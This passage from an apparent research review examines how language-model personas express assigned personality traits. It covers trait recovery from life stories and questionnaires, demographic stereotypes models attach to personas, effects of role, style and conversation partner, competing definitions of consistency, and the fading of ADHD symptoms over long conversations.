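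A second control would leave out the conversation. The extracting model would rewrite the athlete's original description as a new persona card, and the questionnaires would follow as usual. If Emotionality rose by 0.2 points without a conversation and by 0.5 with one, the conversation would account for about 0.3. The control would also give a fairer baseline for judging the correlations. If extraction alone brought them down to .7, then .65 after a conversation would be a good result.

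A conversation on a neutral topic, such as which phone to buy, would show how much of the result depends on the upsetting subject. But it would also remove the request for help, so it wouldn't distinguish real distress from the model's habit of writing help-seekers in a certain way.

Giving two athletes the same injury would do that better. One could be self-reliant and hard to worry, and the other anxious and in need of company. If the model was portraying their personalities, both could be upset, but they would react differently. The first might ask about recovery times, while the second might want reassurance. If readers gave the two athletes nearly the same scores, the model would be portraying a generic injured athlete and ignoring their personalities.

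Researchers need a separate test of how much the extracting model contributes to the shift. They could keep the conversations as they are and ask the model to describe both how the person feels today and what they are probably like in an ordinary month. If the second description brought Emotionality back down, the original extraction had probably treated a temporary state as a trait. But the model might lower every score when told to discount the mood, so researchers would also need to check that the correlations with the original scores improved.

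Finally, they could generate each conversation twice, once with the trait scores in the prompt and once with only the background description. Higher correlations in the first version would show that the model can carry assigned traits into dialogue when the prompt states them. If Emotionality still rose by the same amount with the scores included, missing information wouldn't be the cause.

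## From trait scores to a written person and back to scores

Wu and colleagues may never have shown the model the trait scores that its support conversations were supposed to preserve. Two studies published in 2026 avoided this problem by starting with completed questionnaires, which they turned into written people and then back into scores. In one, models wrote life stories from the scores of 290 real people. In the other, models turned 826 sets of simulated answers into invented people, and gave each one a gender, race and political outlook that the answers didn't mention.

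### Life stories for 290 real people

The real people came from a dataset about how strangers choose partners for a shared task. In *PARSEL*, Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) recruited 297 UK residents online, 166 of them women, with an average age of 37. All the participants answered the HEXACO-60 and scales for social anxiety, trust and psychopathic traits. A week later they had three-minute video conversations with the other members of a small group.

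The life-story experiment, from April 2026, used 290 of these profiles. Claude Opus 4.6 first turned each person's scores into a prose portrait that avoided the questionnaire's wording. A second model read the portrait and answered a 24-part interview as that person, producing a life story of around 8,000 words that covered topics such as the chapters of their life, a hard challenge and a core value. A third model then read only this story and filled in the HEXACO-60 for its narrator.

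When GPT-4.1 wrote the stories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them, the recovered scores correlated with the originals at .75 on average. Stories by Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well, at .74. Sonnet was the best reader but a fairly weak writer, since the scores other models recovered from its stories correlated with the originals at only about .65.

The same people's traits were much harder to read from their real conversations:

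| Text | Correlation with the person's own scores, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|
| Prose portrait | .84 to .91 |
| Life story by GPT-4.1 | .68 to .83 |
| Real conversations | .05 to .42 |

Some of the gap arises because a three-minute chat is far shorter than a life story. But a model writing from a personality portrait also has little else to write about, while real people talk about the weather, the task and whatever the other person brings up. The experiment shows that models can put assigned traits into a text and find them again, but not that they can read personality this well from ordinary human writing.

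### Is .75 close to a human limit?

The researchers describe .75 as 85 per cent of the human ceiling, meaning the agreement between people's scores when they take the questionnaire twice. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, gave 416 people the 100-statement inventory twice, about 13 days apart. The median correlation for the six traits was .88. For the sixty statements that the PARSEL participants answered, it was .86, and .75 would be 87 per cent of that ceiling.

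Retest reliability is a useful benchmark, but the models' correlations can exceed it. When people answer a questionnaire twice, their mood and their reading of a statement may change in between. The models received the first score, including any chance error in it, and only had to pass it on, so perfect transmission would give a correlation of 1. Sonnet's readings of the prose portraits reached .91 for one trait, above the highest retest correlation that Henry and colleagues found for the HEXACO-60, which was .89.

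A correlation of .75 also allows sizeable errors in individual scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points both before and after, the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. The scores are accurate enough to separate a bold person from a timid one, but not to rank two people near the middle.

### Did the narrators just announce their traits?

A story would be easy to score if its narrator declared, "I worry about everything." The researchers searched all 2.3 million words of the stories for sentences that shared most of their words with a HEXACO statement and found none. But the average story contained about eight self-descriptions that overlapped with a statement in theme, so the narrators did state some of their traits in other words. In another check, models correctly matched stories to portraits stripped of biographical details 79 per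 cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The researchers also compared the stories with how the same people had talked in their video conversations. Models rated both for ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability. The correlations were weak, averaging .18, with a high of .27 for vulnerability. The paper reports that nine of the ten are significant after correction for multiple tests, but only five have *p*-values below the corrected threshold of .005. The other four meet only the usual threshold of .05.

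One of the weaker links was between Emotionality and variability. Narrators with high Emotionality swung more between positive and negative sections of their stories (a correlation of .30), and real people with high Emotionality varied more from one conversation to the next (.17). This fits whole trait theory, which treats a trait as a spread of states.

### Emotionality without a plea for help

The high correlations don't show whether life stories make personas more emotional and less extraverted, as the support conversations did, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves a correlation unchanged. Some evidence comes from a control in which models received no personality, answered the HEXACO-60 as themselves, and then told a life story, which Sonnet scored.

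| Model | Extraversion: questionnaire | Extraversion: life story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Extraversion rose in one model and fell very slightly in the other two. Emotionality rose in all three, by 1.2 to 1.7 points. So Emotionality can rise without anyone asking for help, perhaps because a life story needs fear, loss and attachment, while a questionnaire can be answered by denying them.

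Another explanation for the rise is that the models' questionnaire scores for Emotionality were between 1.0 and 1.3, at the bottom of the scale, so almost any disagreement between the questionnaire and the reader would have raised them. Even after the rise, they were below the human average of 3.29. The result is therefore weak evidence about personas that start with ordinary scores.

The narrators' answers to the interview question about a life challenge offer a better clue to what happened in the support conversations. They fell into two main groups. Narrators who were still struggling, using phrases such as "a knot in my chest", tended to have high Emotionality (.41). Those who looked back on a problem they had come to terms with tended to have low Emotionality (−.29). Someone seeking support is nearly always still dealing with the problem. If a reader treats unresolved trouble as a sign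 of Emotionality, the format of a support conversation would raise even a calm persona's score.

The control also shows how far an assigned personality has to shift a model's scores. All three models' self-ratings were at least 4.9 for both Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness, compared with human averages of 3.43 and 3.69. When Sonnet scored GPT-4.1's stories, the portraits removed 1.41 points of a 1.78-point excess in Honesty-Humility. Training that makes models polite and helpful is an obvious possible cause of the high scores. Removing the safety training from one model, Gemma 3 27B, made its portraits of the 15 most difficult profiles less accurate, which is evidence against this explanation, but 15 profiles are too few to settle the question.

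### One set of answers, five different people

*The Personality Trap* used a short version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, with 24 yes-or-no questions. There are six questions each for Extraversion, Neuroticism, Psychoticism and the Lie scale, which detects people who claim to be more virtuous than is plausible. Each scale runs from 0 to 6.

The original answers came from 826 simulated students at Spanish universities, 655 women and 171 men, mostly aged about 19. Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent the students and answer the questionnaire as each of them in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* The 2026 experiment gave five models from 2024 only these answers. The models wrote a biography to fit each set, filled in demographic details and then answered the questionnaire again as that person.

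One set of answers described a quiet, honest, independent person who worried a little. From these answers, GPT-4o created a 34-year-old female freelance writer in Boston. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created a female accountant in Minneapolis, GPT-3.5 a female marketing manager, Llama 3.1 70B a male software engineer in Portland, and Llama 3.2 3B a male technology worker in New York. The original Neuroticism score was 1, because the only relevant "yes" was to being a worrier. GPT-4o's persona scored 4. GPT-4o had expanded that one answer into a broader anxiety, writing in her biography that she often worries her standards will slip.

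### Small errors on a scale with two positions

Errors that large were unusual in the stronger models. The table gives the average absolute difference between the original and recovered scores, in points out of 6. The last two columns give the correlation with the matching trait on a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire that the personas also completed.

| Model | Error: Extraversion | Error: Neuroticism | Error: Psychoticism | Error: Lie | *r*: Extraversion | *r*: Neuroticism |
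|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | .99 | .91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.07 | .98 | .93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.09 | .99 | .93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.09 | .96 | .75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 1.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 | .94 | .70 |

These biographies had no consistent effect on average Neuroticism, which rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three models, hardly moved in GPT-4o and fell by 0.7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Average Extraversion stayed within 0.3 points of the original in every model.

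This test was easier than the life-story test because the model that wrote the biography had already seen the answers to the questions it would later be asked, and it often paraphrased them. One biography says that its subject "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which is nearly a question from the Extraversion scale. The test also didn't use an independent model to read the text.

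Extraversion was especially easy because a model could recover most scores from one fact about each person, whether they were an introvert or an extravert. GPT-4o's personas averaged 2.16 with a standard deviation of 2.85. If 36 per cent of them had scored 6 and the rest 0, the average would be 2.16 and the standard deviation 6 × √(.36 × .64), or 2.88, so nearly all of them must have been at one extreme or the other. The simulated students had been almost as polarised, whereas the real Spanish students in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison averaged 4.56 with a standard deviation of 1.83.

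That also explains the reliability figures. Cronbach's alpha for Extraversion was between .95 and 1.00, and at 1.00 the answers to all six questions practically always agreed. Alpha ranged from .87 to .94 for Neuroticism and only from .39 to .64 for Psychoticism, though that scale is unreliable in people too. The researchers take the high values as a sign of coherent personas. The answers aren't random, since shuffled answers with the same averages had alphas near zero. But the correlation of .99 between two different Extraversion questionnaires is higher than the .92 that Henry and colleagues' human participants reached with the same one.

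The models had more trouble with extreme personalities. The researchers changed the answers to give everyone the maximum Neuroticism score and, in a separate run, the maximum Psychoticism score. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B recovered at least 5.9 of the 6 points for Neuroticism, while the two weaker models recovered about 4. For Psychoticism, the averages ranged from 5.51 for Claude to 2.75 for Llama 3.2 3B.

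### The demographics nobody asked about

About 79 per cent of the simulated students who gave the answers were women. Among the new personas, the share of women ranged from zero to 91 per cent, depending on the model. The table shows what each model supplied with the original answers and, after the arrow, with Psychoticism at its maximum. The original figures are averages over ten runs, and the figures after the arrow are averages over five.

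| Model | Women, % | Non-binary, % | White, % | Politically progressive, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 → 5 | 29 → 89 | 99 → 90 | 35 → 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 → 1 | 3 → 97 | 62 → 6 | 9 → 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 → 89 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 89 → 90 | 16 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 → 5 | 0 → 0.4 | 99 → 99 | 37 → 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 65 → 99 |

No question concerns race, so GPT-4o is mainly using a default when it makes 99 per cent of its people white. It would probably do much the same with any description that left race out. A change between the figures before and after the arrow is evidence of an association, because the researchers altered only the personality information.

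The largest such change is the rise in non-binary personas in GPT-4o and Claude. LGBTQ+ identities also rose, from 30 to 94 per cent in GPT-4o and from 3 to 99 per cent in Claude. The researchers know of no evidence linking Psychoticism to these identities in people. Because psychologists associate Psychoticism with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the researchers worry that the models are pathologising these groups.

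The questions suggest a somewhat different stereotype, one without aggression. To score 6, a persona must be willing to take dangerous drugs, be untroubled by debt and by mistakes at work, want to do away with marriage, prefer their own way to the rules, and deny that following society's rules is better. The Lie answers also did not change, averaging 5.89 out of 6, so these people say they have never cheated or taken advantage of anyone. GPT-4o's example is an honest freelance artist in Portland who thinks marriage is outdated.

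The models therefore seem to associate being non-binary with rejecting convention rather than with hostility. Psychoticism's correlations with the Big Five support this. In the unaltered populations, it correlated with Openness at .50 to .71. Its correlation with Agreeableness, which should be negative, was close to zero in four models and positive in the fifth. The association is still a crude stereotype, and a user who asked for an unconventional character would get nearly the same person every time.

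### Why the reverse inference is only indirect evidence

The strength of an association can be very different when a model infers traits from demographics instead of the other way round. If *T* is a trait and *D* a demographic group, Bayes' rule gives

P(*T* | *D*) = P(*D* | *T*) P(*T*) / P(*D*).

Suppose that 20 people in a population of 1,000 have the maximum Psychoticism score, and that 89 per cent of them are non-binary, compared with 29 per cent of everyone else, as in GPT-4o's two populations. About 302 people are then non-binary, and 18 of them, or 6 per cent, have the maximum score, compared with 2 per cent of the whole population. The association remains, but a typical non-binary person in this population isn't especially high in Psychoticism.

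Language models also don't have to follow Bayes' rule, because they answer the two kinds of prompt separately. The better check is to run the inference both ways, which is possible for Neuroticism. On the English questionnaire, Ferreira and colleagues' simulated women scored 3.31 and the men 2.19. Women also scored higher among real students. In the reverse direction, raising Neuroticism to its maximum increased the number of women GPT-4o generated from 57 to 97 per 100 men. Both results link higher Neuroticism with women, although they come from different versions of GPT-4o.

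No such check exists for Psychoticism and non-binary people, because all the students in Ferreira and colleagues' study were men or women. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tests what models write when the prompt states a persona's demographic group. Self-descriptions for non-binary personas focused disproportionately on gender identity, and those for Black personas on resilience. This shows that demographic labels evoke stereotypes, but the self-descriptions don't give trait scores.

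Stereotypes attached to separate details may also fail to combine into a plausible personality. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire as 150 Italian students, each with a stated age, gender, field of study, housing situation and work status. With these details, its answers varied more than when it was told only to answer as an Italian student, but less than those of 111 real students.

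However, the pattern of correlations between traits matched the human pattern at only .08, compared with .37 for the plain instruction. Both figures are imprecise because five traits give only ten correlations to compare. Carpi and De Vincenzo suggest that each detail may prompt its own trait-consistent answers, with no unified life history to connect them.

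## How role, partner and setting change the traits a reader sees

In Wu and colleagues' support conversations, every persona played a help-seeker with an upsetting problem and talked to a sympathetic partner. The role, the problem or the partner could have made the personas seem more emotional and less extraverted. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, varied role and speaking style separately from personality. For some traits, role or style affected a reader's impression more than the assigned personality did.

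### Personality, role and style in 54 combinations

The experiment gave each persona either a high level of one Big Five trait or no assigned personality. A list of adjectives described each trait, such as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" for neuroticism. The persona was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. It was also told to speak as emotionally as possible, told to speak as rationally as possible, or given no style instruction. The other speaker had a role but no assigned personality or style.

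GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, wrote 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the persona's five traits in each dialogue from 1 to 5. OpenAI's o3-mini also rated the English dialogues, and its scores correlated with Gemini's at .50 for agreeableness and between .76 and .90 for the other traits. No people rated the dialogues, so the scores show only how other models rate the personas.

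The table uses ω² to show how much of the variation in each English score came from each source. ω² is similar to the η² used earlier for Ji and colleagues' results, but it corrects for differences that would arise by chance. Each row compares personas told to be high in that trait with personas assigned no trait. The last column adds up the effects of particular combinations, such as an open-minded persona in a shop.

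| Trait | Assigned trait | Role | Style | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

Neuroticism followed the prompt closely. Conscientiousness and agreeableness depended far more on style, with rational speakers seeming more conscientious and emotional ones more agreeable.

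The setting mattered a great deal for openness. Among chat partners, the instruction to be curious and imaginative accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. Across all three roles, with no instruction about style, the same instruction accounted for only 25 per cent and role for 42 per cent. A conversation about buying a microwave gives a speaker little chance to show originality. Salespeople came across similarly whichever trait the prompt assigned, except when it was neuroticism.

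These percentages depend partly on the experiment's design. Nagao and colleagues assigned only high levels of each trait, and a model that is polite by default can't become much more agreeable. An instruction to be rude might have had a far larger effect. Style would presumably have had a smaller share if the instruction had been milder than "as emotional as possible". The judge's definition of conscientiousness included "structured responses", and rational speech is almost automatically structured.

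### What an emotional style does to a persona

In one published dialogue, Mary asks her friend Alice what she would like to talk about. Alice has no assigned traits or problem, only the instruction to speak emotionally. She answers that she feels overwhelmed and lonely. By her third turn she describes nights when she thinks nobody would notice if she disappeared, and Mary asks whether she might hurt herself. They spend much of the remaining conversation on breathing exercises and a text to Alice's sister. In the rational version, Mary has the problem, and Alice ranks Mary's tasks for Monday by deadline and impact.

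The paper shows average scores only in charts, but its test statistics indicate how typical this was. In the chat role, every persona told to be neurotic scored 5 whatever its style, so style affected only the personas with no assigned trait. Let *a* be their average neuroticism with the rational style or none, assuming these two were equal, and *a* + *d* their average with the emotional style. The *F* values were 35.34 for style and 699.58 for personality, which implies

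*d*² / (5 − *a* − *d*/3)² = 9 × 35.34 / 699.58,

and so *d* is about 0.55 × (5 − *a*). The emotional style therefore moved neuroticism a little over half of the way from its usual level to the maximum. If the usual level was 2, for example, it rose to about 3.65.

Emotional speech can be happy, and Alice could have been thrilled about a holiday, but GPT-5.2 seems to associate it with distress. The association seems weaker in Japanese, where the same instruction raised neuroticism less. This may explain part of the shift in Wu and colleagues' help-seekers, since a support conversation calls for emotional talk. It doesn't explain why they became less extraverted, because only the rational style lowered extraversion in Nagao and colleagues' experiment.

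### The same instruction in four settings

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) kept the personality instruction the same and changed the whole situation. They assigned an agent a high or low level of one Big Five trait, but the paper doesn't name the language model behind it. The agent made small talk, demanded a refund from a seller, agreed with a partner on which artworks to save from a fire, or comforted someone in distress. Its partner never had an assigned personality.

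In a model's judgments of the transcripts, high and low personas differed most clearly in the small talk and the fire task, and less clearly in the refund dispute and the comforting task. The comforting result would make sense if nearly everyone sounds kind when consoling a friend.

The assigned traits also affected decisions. Agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of their refund by the end of the dispute, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10 per cent. Extraverts reached agreement in 80 per cent of the fire tasks and introverts in 40 per cent, but in the refund disputes extraverts reached agreement in 10 per cent and introverts in 20 per cent. All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so a single conversation may account for the reversal.

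Han and colleagues interpret their results through whole trait theory. They favour calling the changes adaptation rather than inconsistency, because the changes fitted the goals and mood of each task.

Their word counts don't fit that interpretation well. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. A person would surely use fewer cheerful words in an angry refund dispute than in small talk. Either the agents hardly adapted their vocabulary to the setting, or the word counts didn't capture the change.

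### The partner's influence

A partner can make two personas harder to tell apart. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) showed this with two GPT-3.5 personas. The "creative" persona was extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and the "analytical" persona was the opposite on all five traits. When each agent wrote a personal story alone, a simple classifier using counts of different kinds of words identified the persona 98.5 per cent of the time. When each agent read a story by the opposite persona before writing its own, accuracy fell to 66.15 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The creative persona changed more, using more words for sadness and other negative emotions.

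Some of this convergence may come from subject matter, because an agent that has just read a sad story may write a sad one too. Some stories also mentioned the agent's personality, despite instructions not to, which could have made the original 98.5 per cent easier to reach.

The questionnaire results were different. The creative persona's answers stayed steady, while the analytical persona's scores moved towards the creative persona's. This shift was larger after the analytical persona had written alone than after it had read a partner's story, so it seems to have come from writing the story rather than from the partner.

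*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* describes debates in which the models replied to each other, unlike Frisch and Giulianelli's agents. GPT-4o debated topics such as nuclear energy with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B or a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The prompts set all five traits to high or low and told the debaters not to mention them. A word-counting program recovered GPT-4o's assigned agreeableness 68 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 65 per cent with Llama, but only 52 per cent with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model often ignored its instructions and wrote replies of uneven length, so GPT-4o may have been responding to a poor debater rather than to a different personality.

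GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama also judged the debaters' traits. They identified more than 90 per cent of the debaters with high agreeableness, openness or conscientiousness, but did much worse on those with low levels. The 90 per cent isn't very informative, because a judge that called every debater agreeable would find all the agreeable ones. For extraversion and neuroticism, the judges did worse on the high levels and missed many of them.

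The judges also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from .10 to .29 for extraversion and from .24 to .69 for agreeableness.

Neuroticism was the easiest trait to convey in Nagao and colleagues' dialogues and one of the hardest in these debates. GPT-5.2 is a newer model, but the prompts also differed. A persona told only to be anxious, tense and worrying has a single, vivid trait to express. The debaters had to express five traits, each given only as a label such as "Neuroticism: High", in under 50 words while arguing about public policy.

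### When does a change count as a failure?

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, take the stricter view. They define consistency as giving coherent responses as the same persona across different tasks and runs. Five open models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. The researchers scored the questionnaires, and GPT-4o labelled the other responses, for instance as introverted or extraverted. They then measured how mixed the labels were with entropy, which for two labels is

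*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share with one of the labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they are evenly split. Personas with assigned personalities averaged from .25 for Qwen 2.5 32B to .42 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Neutral responses count as inconsistent too, because Reusens and colleagues require a persona to show its traits noticeably. They treat a neutral response as a random choice between the labels. Suppose an introvert gives eight introverted replies and two neutral ones about music. The neutral replies count as one introverted and one extraverted, so *p* is .9 and the entropy is .47. Another introvert gives nine introverted replies and one saying it is eager to host a party for two hundred strangers. The entropy is again .47, although only the second persona has acted out of character.

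A strict standard has practical value. Reusens and colleagues are concerned with uses such as healthcare and education, where unpredictable behaviour could do harm. They also found that models had particular trouble playing antagonistic or careless characters, which looks more like a bias towards pleasant behaviour than a response to the situation.

Han and colleagues are right that a persona equally talkative at a party and a funeral would be unrealistic. But if every change that follows the situation counts as adaptation, almost any change could be defended this way. Alice's despair followed quite predictably from her instructions, but that doesn't make it a realistic response to being asked what she'd like to talk about.

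### A fixed identity with a changing state

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, propose judging the two kinds of consistency separately. In their system, a character's identity never changes. Its state consists of a mood, which moves quickly, and a sense of meaning and a capacity to cope with stress, which move slowly. After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much the event would affect this particular character, and the program adds the change to the current state. A judge then scores each reply as

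score = min(identity, (mood + meaning and stress) / 2),

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Taking the minimum means that convincing emotion can't compensate for a break in character.

One of the characters, Lisa Chen, is an anxious, introverted journalist. Given an ordinary fixed description of her, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 for identity, .88 for meaning and stress, and .24 for mood, for an overall score of .56. The model kept her traits intact but didn't portray her changing mood. Across five characters and three models, the full system raised the average score from .73 to .92. Nearly all the improvement was in mood, which rose from .57 to .98, as identity had already averaged .95.

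The comparison favours the full system, though. The ordinary prompts kept the character's mood at a neutral 5 out of 10 throughout, so low scores for mood were to be expected. The full system also rewrote replies that its own judge had scored badly. Judges from other companies also scored the full system higher, but GPT-4o had set how each event ought to make the character feel. Qi and colleagues had no evidence of how a real person like Lisa would react.

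The separation is useful because a single consistency score can't distinguish Lisa's delight at winning a major award, which is appropriate, from sudden swagger, which is out of character.

### What human-like variation would look like

A person's behaviour on one occasion has four parts:

behaviour = usual level + effect of the situation on everyone + this person's own reaction to the situation + noise.

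Two bus drivers will probably both be quieter at a funeral than at a party, which is a shared effect of the setting. But one might be talkative with passengers and silent at family dinners, while the other is the reverse. These individual reactions recur when the same situation does.

A human-like group of personas would therefore differ in their usual trait levels, shift with the situation in the directions that people do, and have individual reactions that recur when the situation does. The sizes of these effects should also be close to those in people. By the estimates Bauditz and colleagues cite, stable differences between people account for 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in momentary behaviour. Only repetition can distinguish an individual reaction from noise, so a proper test has to put each persona in each situation at least twice.

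Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave models a Big Five questionnaire before and after telling them about a location or a life event, and compared the results with published findings on people. After GPT-4o-mini was told about a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. The researchers conclude that models react far more strongly to life events than people do, although they describe the human comparison as qualitative. Their summary figures are also hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4's average change after a divorce is much smaller than GPT-4o-mini's (0.071 against 1.462), yet the text reports larger changes in Claude's individual traits.

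GPT-4o-mini averaged 55.1 for neuroticism when told to score high and 13.5 when told to score low. A divorce raised the low scores by as much as 6.2 points and lowered the high ones by 2.7, so the gap shrank from about 42 points to about 33. The anxious and calm personas were still easy to tell apart, though it's less human-like for an anxious persona to become calmer after a divorce.

### Reddit users as the human standard

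*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the pattern. It used a dataset from *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which contains three posts from different forums for each of 1,667 Reddit users. Stable differences between users accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variation in Big Five scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 took on personas with a fixed trait and rated itself in character, the figure was 91 per cent, or 80 per cent if the prompt also mentioned the forum. In a third version, a program chose an "identity state" to suit the person and the forum, and Claude acted it out. The figure then fell to 28.5 per cent on average, although it was about 50 to 60 per cent for three of the five traits.

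The Reddit figure is probably much too low to serve as a human standard. The scores didn't come from the users. GPT-4o had answered questionnaires as the author of each post, working from features that two different methods had extracted. Scores for the same trait from the two methods correlated at only .06 on average, which suggests that they are mostly noise. If 6 per cent of the variation in a score is real, a true share of 25 per cent will show up as 1.5 per cent, very close to what Harry and Feng found. Averaging the two methods would raise that only to about 3 per cent. (Harry and colleagues had originally put the share at 26 to 28 per cent. The later figure corrects for having only three posts per user, which doesn't remove errors in scoring the posts.)

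Fixed personas still look too rigid compared with the better human estimate of 18 to 33 per cent. But the test made rigidity likely, because the prompt stated a trait and the model then had to rate that same trait.

Harry and Feng also checked whether the simulations matched each user's individual reactions. The correlations were .026 and .025 for the two fixed-persona versions and .004 for the version with identity states. No user appeared twice in the same forum, so the measured human reactions included all the noise in the scores. Harry and Feng acknowledge that the test can't tell the three versions apart.

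Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed description, however detailed, can't reproduce a person's individual reactions if its writer had no information about those reactions. The result depends heavily on that condition. "Talkative with passengers, silent at family dinners" is a fixed description, but it contains the kind of information that the proof excludes. Harry and Feng accept that the proof wouldn't cover a description built from someone's behaviour in several situations. Adding two or three such contrasts to a persona card might therefore help more than adding another paragraph of general traits.

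Fixed personas' reactions to a situation may also depend on trivial wording. In a second test, Harry and Feng simulated a survey of 829 Black American adults about advertisements for a clinical trial. In the real survey, an advertisement about managing blood pressure did relatively worse both with people who trusted the healthcare system and with people who distrusted it. The fixed personas reproduced the direction of five of six such effects. When the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme, the personas reproduced none.

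None of these experiments gave people and personas the same conversational tasks, but Nagao and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. People who had completed a personality questionnaire could chat with a stranger, sell a microwave and buy one, each on two separate days, and personas with matching scores could do the same tasks. Human readers could then rate both sets of transcripts without knowing which was which.

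## Trait expression over many turns, and what slows its decline

Nagao and colleagues had judges score each ten-turn dialogue once, as a whole, and most other experiments on conversation did the same. A single score can't reveal persona drift, because a character who is vividly anxious for three messages and bland for the next seven may get the same rating as one who is mildly anxious throughout. In 2026, a Berlin group published experiments that scored conversations at several points. Their personas had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the symptoms faded from what the personas wrote while their questionnaire answers stayed the same.

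### Steady answers, fading symptoms

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms. They also tested a default version with no persona description. The models included GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Each persona talked about a typical working day for 18 turns. Its partner, also a model, asked simple open questions and offered no opinions.

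At turns 6, 12 and 18, the persona answered a 12-statement index, scored from 0 to 36, from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales. Three models that couldn't see the persona's instructions then rated the conversation so far on the observer version of the index.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
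| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Default | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The fall of 3.5 points for high-symptom personas may understate the change, because the observers rated all the text up to each checkpoint. Their average ratings were 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0. If each rating was the average of the six-turn stretches read so far, the second stretch alone would have scored 13.1 (2 × 15.3 − 17.5) and the third 11.4 (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3), a fall of about 6 points from the first. But observers may not average this way, and the researchers suggest that models may judge longer texts differently.

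High-symptom and moderate-symptom personas also became harder to tell apart. The gap between their average observer ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 3.2, and ratings within each group became more spread out. In standard deviations, the gap fell from about 1.3 to 0.8.

The decline varied a lot by model. High-symptom personas lost 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 and only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The decline was somewhat smaller when descriptions rated each symptom out of 7 (2.7 points) than when they used words (4.0 points).

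### How far the ratings can be trusted

To check the observer ratings, five psychologists with master's degrees rated 20 texts without knowing which persona had produced them. The intraclass correlation between their average ratings and the models' was .95 (95% confidence interval .57 to .99). The models therefore seem to apply the scale much as trained people do.

However, the psychologists read accounts of a working day, each written by a model in a single reply, not the long conversations. In the conversations, agreement among the three rating models fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. The 20 accounts also ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones. Raters who can tell such extremes apart will agree closely, even if they would miss a change of 3.5 points.

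ADHD symptoms suit this kind of experiment because they have official definitions and an established observer scale, but they are an imperfect stand-in for HEXACO traits. A low-symptom persona has no distinctive behavior to express, so its rating can't fall much below 0.1. But low HEXACO scores describe distinctive people. A persona with low Agreeableness, for example, has to hold grudges and lose its temper, and it could stop doing so as the conversation goes on.

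Models also show almost no ADHD symptoms by default, so an ADHD persona that becomes bland looks the same as one that reverts to the model's usual character. Measuring HEXACO traits could distinguish the two, because models without a persona rate themselves close to 5 for Honesty-Humility. A manipulative persona reverting to that default would become conspicuously honest.

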